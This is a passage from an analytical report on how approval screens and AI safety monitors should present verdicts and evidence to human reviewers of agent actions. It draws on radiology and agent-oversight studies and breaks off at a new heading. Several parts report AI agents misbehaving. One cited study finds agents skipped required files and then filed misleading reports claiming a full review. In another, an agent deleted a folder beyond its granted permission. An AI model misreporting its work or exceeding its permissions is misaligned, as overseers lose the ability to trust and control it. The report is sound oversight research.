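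The rates would not stay the same in practice. Each participant made only 12 decisions after two practice trials, so the experiment could not show habituation to repeated prompts. People who rarely see a harmful request may stop reading the consequence statement, just as they stop reading commands.

### Clearer traces and false confidence

A display can also be easier to use without helping people find more errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. Each involved 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent's trace, the record of what it did, consisted of written steps, summaries and screenshots.

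In the first study, participants supervised the agent with this ordinary trace and missed small errors that changed the result. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the child's price, so it estimated one, and only three of those six participants noticed.

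The second study compared three ways of summarising the trace. Participants recognised wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a specification listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the ranking is only suggestive. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart mostly shows the agent's plan, which can be sensible even when the agent carries out a step badly.

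In the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement was marked with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked to the relevant steps. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

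The published averages make it possible to work out the number of decisions behind them. Confidence is on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Participant's judgment | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong answer | 11 of 24, confidence 3.6 | 11 of 24, confidence 4.8 |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 13 of 24, confidence 3.5 | 13 of 24, confidence 4.2 |
| Accepted a right answer | 22 of 24, confidence 5.0 | 24 of 24, confidence 4.7 |

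Participants caught no more errors with the new display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from their rejecting two fewer right answers. They caught errors faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271, but were more confident in the errors they accepted. With the ordinary trace, they were noticeably less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones. That difference disappeared with the new display, so a reviewer's doubt would no longer be a useful reason to ask for a second opinion. The size of the effect is very uncertain because it is based on 11 decisions in each condition.

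The green ticks may be partly responsible. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the ticks may have raised confidence. Each tick was in effect a verdict based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still received a tick.

Agents' own accounts are a poor source for an approval screen. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, in which the agent either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. The ledger avoids this problem by recording the agent's tool calls.

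### Evidence that people can click through

Another approach lets people examine the evidence where the agent found it. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes a system that picks out the web pages an agent relied on and reopens them live, with the agent's filters and searches in place and the relevant parts highlighted. For example, if an agent looking for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit searches in Highland Park by mistake, the user can see the wrong location on the page and correct it there.

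Fourteen people checked eight answers, four of which were wrong. They checked half with HANSEL and half with the agent's answer and ordinary links, and could read the agent's full trace in both cases.

| | Ordinary links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answer when the agent was right | 89.3% | 96.4% |
| Right final answer when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Average time when the participant's final answer was right | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
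| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.8 | 6.1 |

People worked faster and were much more confident with HANSEL, but the differences in accuracy could be due to chance. When the agent was wrong, the gain was two more right answers out of 28. The study doesn't report confidence separately for right and wrong answers, so it's unclear whether HANSEL produced false confidence. However, some participants only checked that the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether those actions were correct.

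Participants also rated HANSEL higher than ordinary links for helping them identify problems (4.0 versus 2.6 out of five), though this benefit barely appears in the accuracy figures.

Both HANSEL and the Magentic-UI display concern finished work, where a person can sometimes repeat the task and compare results. A reviewer deciding whether to send a file can't test the decision by sending it first. More encouragingly, participants' stated confidence matched their accuracy better with the ledger than with the log. But every consequence statement participants saw in the ledger was correct, whereas some of the ticks in Magentic-UI were false.

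### Is a consequence statement a verdict in another form?

A consequence statement sometimes comes close to being a verdict. If the screen shows the quote "summary totals only" followed by a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, the reviewer will quickly see the conflict. The monitor also makes a judgment about what matters by selecting which of many recorded facts to put above the buttons.

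People using the ledger still approved 24.2% of harmful requests, so they did not treat every statement about such a request as a verdict to reject it. They apparently had to work out what the statement meant, and sometimes failed. This is a drawback of leaving the decision to the reviewer, since a correct "block" label might have prevented some of those approvals.

A consequence statement helps when the monitor has the facts right but draws the wrong conclusion, as Anthropic's monitor often did when it misjudged what the user had agreed to. A "likely safe" label would hide that mistake, while a consequence statement would describe the action and let the reviewer decide whether the user had agreed to it. The reviewer may well know, especially if they are also the user. If they are someone else, the quoted instruction may be too vague for them to tell.

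A true statement can also mislead a reviewer. To avoid losing track of sensitive data, the ledger's monitor treats a new file as inheriting the history of everything the agent read to make it, even if the agent copied none of it. A file of invoice totals therefore has raw invoice rows in its history, because the agent had to read the rows to add them up. A reviewer who sees only that history could reject the file the user asked for. The reviewer has to open the linked events to see whether the agent copied the rows or summed them.

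### When the monitor leaves out the relevant fact

The salary spreadsheet from the first section is a harder case for the ledger because the agent found the file rather than building it, so there are no suspicious earlier steps to show. Unless the monitor checks the attachment's contents, the screen will show only the sales figures, and that could reassure a reviewer about as much as a "likely safe" verdict would.

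People often fail to notice what a text omits. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions the researchers had planted, and about the same share of factual errors.

The ledger's monitor can return "unknown" when evidence is missing, as well as "allowed" or "violation", although the reviewer sees none of these labels. In a separate test without human reviewers, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 harmful actions, returned "unknown" for six and missed seven. A screen could show the reviewer the gaps in the six "unknown" cases, but it would give no warning in the seven missed ones. When the researchers withheld part of the event record, the monitor caught 51 of the 80 harmful actions that depended on earlier steps, compared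 with 69 with the complete record.

Naming a gap can be very effective when the software can identify it. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), AI models reviewed another agent's code. GPT-4.1 caught all 15 artificial omissions when told what was missing, compared with 53% when it wasn't. But the researchers could name the omissions because they had created them. On records of real work, similar evidence also led to more wrongful rejections.

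A monitor can warn that it did not open an attachment without guessing what the attachment contains, but nobody has yet tested whether reviewers would then open it themselves. The ledger's designers acknowledge that a confident but incorrect summary could cause the automation bias they want to prevent, and they call for an experiment with deliberately wrong and incomplete summaries. Until someone runs that experiment, the ledger's results apply only to a monitor that describes every action correctly.

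### Showing real changes and narrowing the permission

Software can sometimes show reviewers what an action has done, so they need not rely on a prediction. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes an agent that asks to build a program after an attacker has tampered with one of the program's components. The approval prompt shows an ordinary build command, but running it reads the user's secret access key and alters the user's settings. The paper's system, YoloFS, lets commands run but holds back their changes to files until the user accepts them. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the changes stayed on hold, and the user could still reject them.

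In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line lists of code changes) less often approved four types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. These developers may be more careful in general. Holding changes back also can't protect a secret that the agent has already read or a file it has already sent, so YoloFS still asks for permission before sensitive access.

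An approval screen can also offer more than yes or no. Four of the 12 participants in the first Magentic-UI study asked for an alternative to accepting or rejecting the agent's suggestion. *Options, Not Clicks* describes ConLeash, which lets users choose how broad a permission to grant. When an agent wants to search for a price list, for example, the user can allow searches in one file or in the whole sales folder. ConLeash then allows similar requests within that limit, but asks again if the agent goes beyond it.

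In an experiment, 16 people chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with ordinary prompts, whose "Always Allow" option covered every future use of the tool. Fifteen preferred ConLeash and one had no preference. These results do not show whether people approved fewer harmful actions with ConLeash.

The researchers also replayed 50 real working sessions in which agents had gone beyond an earlier permission 291 times. ConLeash flagged 278 of these actions, while Claude Code's automated check stopped six. In one session, an agent that had permission to work on one project later deleted a folder belonging to another. The comparison favours ConLeash because the researchers counted violations using ConLeash's own definition of a boundary, and Claude Code's check is for dangerous actions, not for actions that go beyond an earlier permission.

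Narrower permissions limit the damage from a mistaken approval, whatever caused the mistake, but they offer less protection against the approved action itself. In the salary example, a reviewer could allow the agent to send only this spreadsheet to the accountants. The agent would then have to ask before sending another file, but it would already have sent the salaries.

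## Showing the verdict before, after or only on disagreement

A company that wants reviewers to see its monitor's verdict must also decide when to show it. The common advice is to let people decide first and show them the AI's answer afterwards, so that it can't anchor them. In the salary example, a reviewer who sees the mistaken "likely safe" label first may never open the spreadsheet. A reviewer who decides first may open it, find the salaries and choose "reject", but can still switch to "approve" after seeing the label. A third option is to show the verdict only when the reviewer approves an action the monitor has flagged. The monitor didn't flag this action, so the reviewer would never see the mistaken label.

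### Wrong advice before and after a first reading

Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, tested both orders. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms in three phases between March and June 2024. They worked first without AI, then with an AI's recommended BI-RADS category, and finally with the recommendation and a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the areas that most influenced the AI. The researchers shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category without telling the radiologists.

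AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* gives the results for these altered cases:

| | AI's recommendation first | Reader's own decision first |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers counted | Reader followed the wrong recommendation | Reader changed a right answer towards the wrong recommendation |
| Recommendation only | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 61 of 180 (33.9%) |
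| Recommendation and heatmap | 32 of 180 (17.8%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The 36.1% and 33.9% figures count different events, so the difference between them does not measure the benefit of deciding first. Readers who decide first count as giving way only if their first answer was right. The count for readers who see the recommendation first can include people who would have chosen the same wrong category anyway, which is quite likely when that category is next to the right one.

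Suppose readers who decided first chose the right category in 130 of the 180 cases and the AI's wrong category in 20. The 61 changes would then be 47% of their initially right answers. If they also kept the 20 wrong answers, 81 of the 180 final answers (45%) would match the wrong recommendation, more than when the recommendation came first. A fair comparison would count the final answers that match the wrong recommendation under each order, and use the first phase to see how often readers chose that category unaided.

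Still, in 33.9% of these cases, a radiologist had already given the right answer and then changed it, even though they had decided first.

### Did the heatmaps help?

The rates with heatmaps were about half as high, but the heatmap phase always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the same images for the third time in about four months. Gaps of at least a month between phases make it harder to remember particular images, but they don't remove the effects of practice or growing scepticism. Radiologists who noticed in the second phase that many recommendations were wrong could have started the third more sceptical. The rates fell by almost the same amount in both orders, which is consistent with general scepticism, but useful heatmaps could have the same effect. Giving half of the radiologists heatmaps in the second phase would have helped separate these explanations.

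The improvement also looks smaller in the researchers' statistical models, which adjust for other factors. Their odds ratios of 0.56 and 0.61 correspond to a fall to roughly 24% in both orders, rather than 17% or 18%.

The way the researchers created the errors may also have favoured the heatmaps. They altered the recommendation, but the heatmap presumably still showed what had led the AI to its original answer, so an attentive reader might have noticed that the two didn't match. When a real system makes a mistake, the heatmap comes from the same faulty analysis and may support the error.

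It would also help to know whether readers used the heatmaps. An earlier mammography experiment, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, hid its heatmaps behind a button and recorded how often readers opened them and for how long.

More experienced radiologists were only somewhat less likely to follow wrong advice, whether it came before or after their own judgment. The two least experienced followed it in 41.7% of cases when it came first and gave way to it in 38.3% when it came second. For the two most experienced, the figures were 30.0% and 28.3%.

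### Radiologists who rarely changed their minds

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, found much more resistance to late advice. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image. The other eight gave provisional answers first, then clicked a button to see the AI's output and could revise their answers.

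Those eight radiologists made 10,560 judgments and changed only 70 of them after seeing the AI's output. Even when their first answer conflicted with the AI's, they changed it about 5% of the time.

| | AI shown with the image | AI shown after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that agreed with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy where the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
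| Accuracy where the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which radiologists called the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

*Only for findings on which the researchers expected experts to agree most.

The difference in agreement looks small because most findings were absent and easy to dismiss. The AI flagged a finding with a red triangle when its confidence reached 60%. Findings just above and just below that threshold should be about equally likely to be real, so a jump in diagnoses there shows the effect of the flag itself. The estimated jump was 24 percentage points when radiologists saw the AI's output with the image and 11 points when they decided first. The order made little difference for findings that needed immediate care. Radiologists reported 67% of the flagged ones in one group and 65% in the other.

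Deciding before seeing the AI's answer reduced the influence of good advice as well as bad. The AI alone was 94% accurate, better than either group. In the table, people who saw the AI's answer immediately were two points more accurate when it was right and four points less accurate when it was wrong. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. If they are real, deciding first improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong in more than a third of cases.

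Radiologists who had already answered were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged (6% of the time, compared with 11% in the other group). They may have assumed that the AI was wrong because they had already committed to an answer. When a reviewer and a monitor disagree about an agent's action, the reviewer has a good reason to ask a second person, so the approval screen may need to prompt them to do so.

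Two differences may explain why these veterinary radiologists revised their answers less often than the radiologists in the Pesapane experiment. Moving a BI-RADS category by one step is a small change on a question where experts often differ, whereas adding or removing a finding contradicts what the radiologist has just reported. The veterinary radiologists would also have had to reopen a long list of completed answers. The two studies do not establish which difference matters, but they show that people do not revise at a fixed rate. The residents studied by Cîrlig and colleagues fell in between, changing the category in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%.

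### Forcing people to think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested deciding first as one of three "cognitive forcing functions", features that interrupt quick acceptance of an AI's answer. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide before seeing them, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to request them.

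| Right ingredient chosen for removal | No AI | AI at once | AI with a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Where the AI was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

The last row can be calculated from the other two. Forcing functions reduced over-reliance, but they recovered only 19 of the 41 points that people lost when they saw wrong advice immediately. The three forcing functions did not differ significantly, so the benefit was not specific to deciding first.

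People who decided first had to answer each question before seeing the AI's suggestion. On the questions the AI got wrong, the unaided group got 49% right. If the people who decided first also started at 49% and ended near 27%, they gave up almost half of their right answers. As in the Pesapane experiment, people often abandoned a good first judgment.

Forcing functions would raise overall accuracy here if the AI were wrong on more than about a fifth of questions, by the same calculation as for the veterinary radiologists. Both break-even points are rough, but they suggest that deciding before seeing the verdict helps more on cases where the monitor is uncertain than on requests it nearly always judges correctly. Deciding first may also be worthwhile at lower error rates if a harmful approval matters more than a needless rejection.

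Forcing functions don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

People also tend to like these designs less, though the evidence is weaker than some accounts suggest. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that participants in Buçinca's study disliked the interventions. In the study itself, the average preference rating was 3.6 out of 5 with forcing functions and 3.8 without them, and the difference could be due to chance. Participants did rate the forcing functions as more complex, and that difference was statistically reliable. Those who trusted and preferred the system they used also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so user satisfaction is again a poor guide to which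 screen is safer. The veterinary radiologists rated the AI's help with speed at 4.2 out of 7 when they saw its output at once and 2.5 when they decided first.

### When seeing a strong AI first works better

The case for having reviewers decide before they see the AI's verdict is weaker when the AI is usually right. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 American physicians to see an AI's analysis of a written case either before or after giving their own answers. The AI was a customised version of GPT-4 that compared its analysis with the physician's and criticised both.

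| | AI first | Physician first |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

Both differences could be due to chance, although the difference in time became statistically significant when the researchers excluded six physicians who did not follow the instructions. Physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that affect a patient most. The AI alone scored 87%, so the physicians had more to gain from following it than from resisting it. When physicians answered first and then saw the AI, their scores on these decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

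The trial also showed that changing the order can make the AI's opinion less independent. In the group where physicians answered first, they pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but in 48% of a sample of these cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses. This happened in only 3% of cases in the other group, where the AI had not seen any answers.

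On an approval screen, the software should therefore store the monitor's final verdict before the monitor has access to the reviewer's decision. Otherwise a hasty "approve" could make the monitor more likely to return "safe", which the reviewer would take as confirmation.

### Does evidence before the verdict help?

A reviewer can also read the evidence first, then see the verdict before committing to an answer. An experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026) suggests that this order matters. People estimated a value after reading background information, with a numerical anchor shown either before or after that information. On average, their estimates were 51% of the way from the anchor to the true value when the anchor came first and 68% when it came last. The anchors weren't AI verdicts, so the size of this effect may not carry over.

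In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) directly tested the placement of AI output. They asked 278 people to judge four Amazon products: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants rated the product after seeing its description, again after seeing either an AI summary of customer reviews or the reviews themselves, and a third time after seeing whichever they had not yet seen. The researchers made some summaries positive and others negative, so a summary could contradict the reviews.

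The AI summaries had more influence when people saw them before the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence in either position, and they could displace an opinion people had already formed from the summaries, but not the other way around. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful and often underestimated how much the summaries had affected them. Asking reviewers of agent actions may therefore be a poor way to find out whether a verdict sways them.

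These results favour an approval screen that shows the command, the file and the user's instruction before the monitor's conclusion. They also suggest that people who see the verdict first can still change their minds if they read the evidence. Wang and colleagues showed the product reviews to everyone, whereas someone approving an agent's action can skip evidence they have to open, such as a spreadsheet. The experiment also does not show which order leads to fewer mistakes, because opinions about products have no right answer.

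### Speaking up only when a radiologist passes a suspicious scan

Germany's PRAIM study tested the third arrangement in routine breast screening (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). It followed 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each woman's images independently, and if either found them suspicious, a consensus conference decided whether to recall her. The 119 participating radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use a viewer with AI from the company Vara. At least one radiologist used it for 260,739 women, and the rest formed the control group.

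The AI labelled examinations that looked clearly unsuspicious "normal" before anyone read them. For the most suspicious examinations, it showed nothing unless the radiologist judged one normal. A "safety net" alert then appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the suggestion. The AI showed no verdict on the remaining examinations, about two in five.

| Safety net in the AI group | Examinations |
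|---|---|
| AI judged the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist had passed it, so the alert appeared | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the suggestion | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled for further tests | 541 |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 |

Alerts appeared in fewer than one in 100 examinations, and about one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. Radiologists rejected 52% of the alerts, so they were not simply following the software. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts marked real cancers, because finding out requires two to three years of follow-up.

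A second radiologist also read each examination and might have caught some of the 204 cancers, so Eisemann and colleagues probably go too far in stating that these would have been missed without the safety net. But the comparison between groups suggests a benefit of similar size. After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The safety net's 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000.

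After adjustment, recalls were no higher with AI (37.4 per 1,000) than without it (38.3). Before adjustment, they were higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4. The adjustment was necessary because some radiologists used the AI viewer for examinations labelled "normal" and another viewer for the rest, but the finding on recalls depends heavily on it. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that might never have harmed some of these women.

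PRAIM did not compare the safety net with showing the same marks from the start, so it shows that late alerts can work in practice but not that they work better than early ones.

### What the "normal" labels did to reading

By contrast, radiologists saw the AI's "normal" labels before opening the images. They spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with this label, 30 seconds on those without any label and 99 seconds on those in the safety net. The label may not have caused all of the difference, because the examinations labelled "normal" were probably easier and the researchers could not measure reading times in the control group.

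The AI also classified the control group's examinations, which makes it possible to compare what radiologists found in those it considered normal:

| Examinations the AI classed as normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled, per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found, per 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Radiologists in the AI group found cancer in these examinations a little more than half as often. This is weak evidence that the label made them less thorough, because the difference is narrowly within what chance could explain and radiologists chose which examinations to read with AI. Recalls were also slightly higher in the AI group, whereas they would have been lower if the label had simply reassured radiologists.

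Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the labels "may exploit automation bias" to reduce needless recalls. This may be a reasonable trade-off in screening, since the AI missed few of the cancers that radiologists found. On an approval screen, "normal" corresponds to "likely safe", a label that can lead an otherwise careful reviewer to approve a harmful action, but a company can adopt the safety net without the labels.

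### Silent monitors on approval screens

To copy the safety net, a company would let the reviewer decide from the evidence alone and show an alert only if the reviewer approved an action that the monitor had flagged. The alert would describe the problem, for example "this file has a second sheet with salaries". If the reviewer rejected an action that the monitor had rated safe, no alert would appear, so a mistaken "safe" verdict could not lead the reviewer to reverse a correct rejection. However, the monitor could not prevent needless rejections either.

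If reviewers saw every action in the earlier example based on Anthropic's error rates and approved nearly all of them, about one approval in 200 would trigger an alert. One in six of those alerts would be correct. The German radiologists accepted nearly half of their alerts, even though a smaller share of them were correct.

Showing the verdict only on disagreement works only if something other than the monitor's flag causes the escalation, such as a policy of reviewing every outgoing file. Otherwise every approval would contradict the monitor and trigger an alert, and reviewers would click through the alerts by habit.

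Reviewers who see no alert also learn that the monitor agreed with them. They may start to press "approve" by default and look closely only if an alert appears, which would make the first decision worthless. PRAIM can't rule this out, because it did not compare the radiologists' first readings with readings by people who knew they had no safety net. And if the monitor misses the salary sheet, no alert appears and the reviewer has to find it alone.

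### What a first decision secures, and its price

Having reviewers decide before they see the verdict reliably produces a record of what they thought without it. Everett and colleagues used such records to calculate physicians' performance without AI (75%), so they didn't need a separate unaided group. A company could use them to measure how often its reviewers catch what the monitor misses, and how often they abandon a correct decision after seeing the verdict.

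*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a suitable record, in which accountants enter their conclusion, the main evidence for it and their confidence from 0 to 100% before the software reveals the AI's output. The paper leaves open whether this reduces harmful reliance or strengthens a mistaken first opinion. Cohen and colleagues found that each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale went with 42% lower odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer, which suggests that people hold on to answers they are confident in. This protects confident reviewers' correct answers but also makes their mistakes harder to correct.

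Recording the reviewer's first decision also helps little unless the company uses the record. If only the final decision counts, a reviewer who found the salaries can still change "reject" to "approve" after seeing "likely safe". The software can keep both decisions, and the company can set a rule for cases where they differ, such as sending them to a second person.

No study here timed this procedure for agent actions. The veterinary radiologists took about 190 seconds per image on average in either order, but individual times varied too much to exclude a modest delay. The physicians took 57 seconds longer when they answered first, about 9% of a case lasting more than ten minutes. In the analysis limited to those who followed the instructions, they took 92 seconds longer. The extra time is acceptable for a serious escalation that deserves several minutes. For a routine prompt that someone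 answers in eight seconds, typing a reason and a confidence level could take longer than the decision, and people would probably enter anything that let them continue.

A safety net adds much less work. In PRAIM, safety-net examinations took 69 seconds longer than unlabelled ones. Even if every alert added that much time, the average increase across all examinations would be under one second. Reviewers would have to write down reasons only when they wanted to override an alert.

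## Choosing which escalations carry a verdict and how the two judgments are joined

A company can choose to show verdicts only on the escalations where they are likely to improve the reviewer's decision. It also needs a rule for combining the reviewer's answer with the monitor's, and that rule determines how much damage a misleading verdict can do.

### When a verdict is worth showing

Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, measure the value of showing people a piece of information on a given kind of case:

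value = error rate without it − error rate with it

Suppose that showing reviewers a verdict lowers their error rate on outgoing spreadsheets from 12% to 8% but raises it on deletion commands from 5% to 9%. The company should show verdicts on spreadsheets and hide them on deletion commands. If it can show verdicts on only a tenth of its cases, it should pick the tenth where it expects them to reduce errors most.

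To estimate these values, the method shows each case to some people with the information and to others without it, then trains a model to predict both error rates. Giacchetta and colleagues prove that a policy based on such estimates can do worse than never showing the information, although the possible loss shrinks as the estimates improve. They also estimate error rates separately for each true answer, because the same information can reduce one kind of mistake and increase another. Doing this for agent approvals would require many decisions on harmful requests, which are rare.

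In their two user studies, the learned policy did at least as well as letting people choose when to see an AI's prediction, but its advantage depended on the task. One possible reason is that people were less likely to follow predictions they hadn't asked for. If so, reviewers who have to click a button to see a verdict may be more likely to follow it, even if it is wrong.

### One curve for comparing policies

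Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, revised August 2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, propose a method that needs data from only one condition, in which people see the AI's prediction. Two of the three also worked on the chest X-ray study described earlier.

The AI's probabilities must be calibrated, which means that about 30 of every 100 actions it gives a 30% chance of harm really are harmful. The company then measures *V*(*x*), the share of cases that people decide correctly when the screen shows them the probability *x*. This curve is enough to predict the accuracy of three policies:

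- **Automating:** the software picks the more likely answer, which is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger.
- **Showing:** people see *x*, and their accuracy is *V*(*x*).
- **Hiding:** people know only the average probability among the cases they receive, so their accuracy is *V* at that average.

For example, if the monitor gives actions a 30% chance of harm, approving them automatically is right 70% of the time. If reviewers who see "30%" are right 76% of the time, the company should leave the decision to them. At a 5% chance of harm, automatic approval is right 95% of the time, so reviewers who are right only 90% of the time make the result worse.

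Whether it is better to hide or show the exact probability of harm depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose half of the cases have a 40% chance of harm and half have 60%, and reviewers who know only the 50% average are right 62% of the time. Showing them the exact figures helps if their accuracy rises to 66%, makes no difference if it stays at 62%, and makes review worse if they relax so much that it falls to 58%. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which people did better overall with a less precise AI because they put in more effort.

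A company that cares more about missed harms than needless rejections needs a measure other than accuracy, and the method allows one. Suppose a harmful approval is as bad as 20 needless rejections, and reviewers who see "2%" catch 40% of harmful actions and reject 5% of harmless ones. They are right 93.9% of the time, compared with 98% for automatic approval. But per 100 requests, their decisions do as much damage as about 29 needless rejections, compared with 40 for automatic approval, so human review is worthwhile here even though it lowers accuracy.

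The method also assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on its wording or how the AI arrived at it. This is doubtful when the person and the AI rely on much of the same evidence, as a reviewer and a monitor do when both read the same transcript. In the experiment that tested the method, people's judgments and the AI's were only weakly correlated (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones).

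### People worked less when the AI was confident

Agarwal and colleagues ran that experiment online in 2024, using statements based on Wikipedia, about 65% of which were true. GPT-4o, without internet access, supplied the probabilities. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while shown the AI's probability. The researchers got their curve from these judgments. In the second stage, 2,000 other people each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five policies.

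| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | | 73.3% |
| People decide everything | No prediction | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | Exact probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | One of three probabilities: 24%, 57% or 81% | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | No prediction | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | Exact probability | 74.9% |

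The curve from the first stage predicted all five results with people to within 1.6 percentage points. Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about and people decide the uncertain ones worked better than leaving every case to either alone. Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain cases added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance.

People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. They would have done better to follow the AI when it gave a statement less than a 33% or more than a 69% chance of being true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would add only 0.1. The radiologists in the chest X-ray study, by contrast, had reasonable confidence in themselves but still gave the AI too little weight.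 Telling reviewers how accurate a monitor is may therefore do little for those who mainly overrate themselves.

People also spent less time on a statement when the AI's prediction was more confident. In the first stage, they spent about 40% less time when the AI gave the statement a 100% chance of being true than when it gave a 50% chance. Some of the statements with confident predictions may have been easier, but the second stage also included people who saw no prediction. Compared with that group, seeing the probability cut the time per statement by 7.0 seconds when it was above 75%, by 4.4 seconds when it was below 25%, and by 1.0 second in between.

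This did little measurable harm to people's own judgment. The clearest loss was on statements the AI rated as probably false, where people's judgment before taking the AI into account was 2.7 percentage points less accurate. But these participants could find little beyond what a web search would show. A reviewer who sees "98% safe" and doesn't open a spreadsheet may miss the only evidence that matters.

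People have less to add as AI gets more accurate. The researchers used their 2024 curve to predict results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, which was right on 86.4% of statements when it could search the web. The best policy would send 13.9% of the statements to people, but this would raise accuracy by only 0.4 points. If people decided every statement with Sol's predictions shown to them, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. Sol's real accuracy is probably higher than 86.4%, because in 12 of the 20 errors the researchers checked, the supposedly correct answer was wrong or ambiguous.

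### Is showing the verdict better than showing only evidence?

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that people should see the AI's full assessment on every uncertain case they decide. The Google DeepMind experiment seems to contradict this. Confidence-based routing also left people with the uncertain cases there, but showing them evidence alone worked better than showing them a full verdict.

The experiments tested different displays. In the economists' experiment, "full disclosure" meant showing only a probability, with no label, explanation or quotations. The economists compared this with showing no prediction, and never tested showing evidence alone. The DeepMind display that misled people combined a judgment with persuasive reasoning. A calibrated probability near 50% gives people little reason to stop thinking, but an argument for "Accurate" can mislead them even when the AI's confidence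 is barely above 50%.

The results also agree that when the AI is unsure, its conclusion adds almost nothing to what people can work out themselves. Full disclosure came out ahead by 0.2 points, too little to outweigh the losses DeepMind found when the AI was wrong. For uncertain escalations, it is therefore safer to show the evidence without the verdict.

The company can still tell reviewers how often such requests turn out to be harmful. In the fact-checking experiment, people who saw no individual predictions on the uncertain cases knew that 57% of those statements were true. Reviewers can use such an average to decide how suspicious to be in general, and it doesn't push them towards an answer on any one request.

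### What happens when the AI sometimes gives no advice

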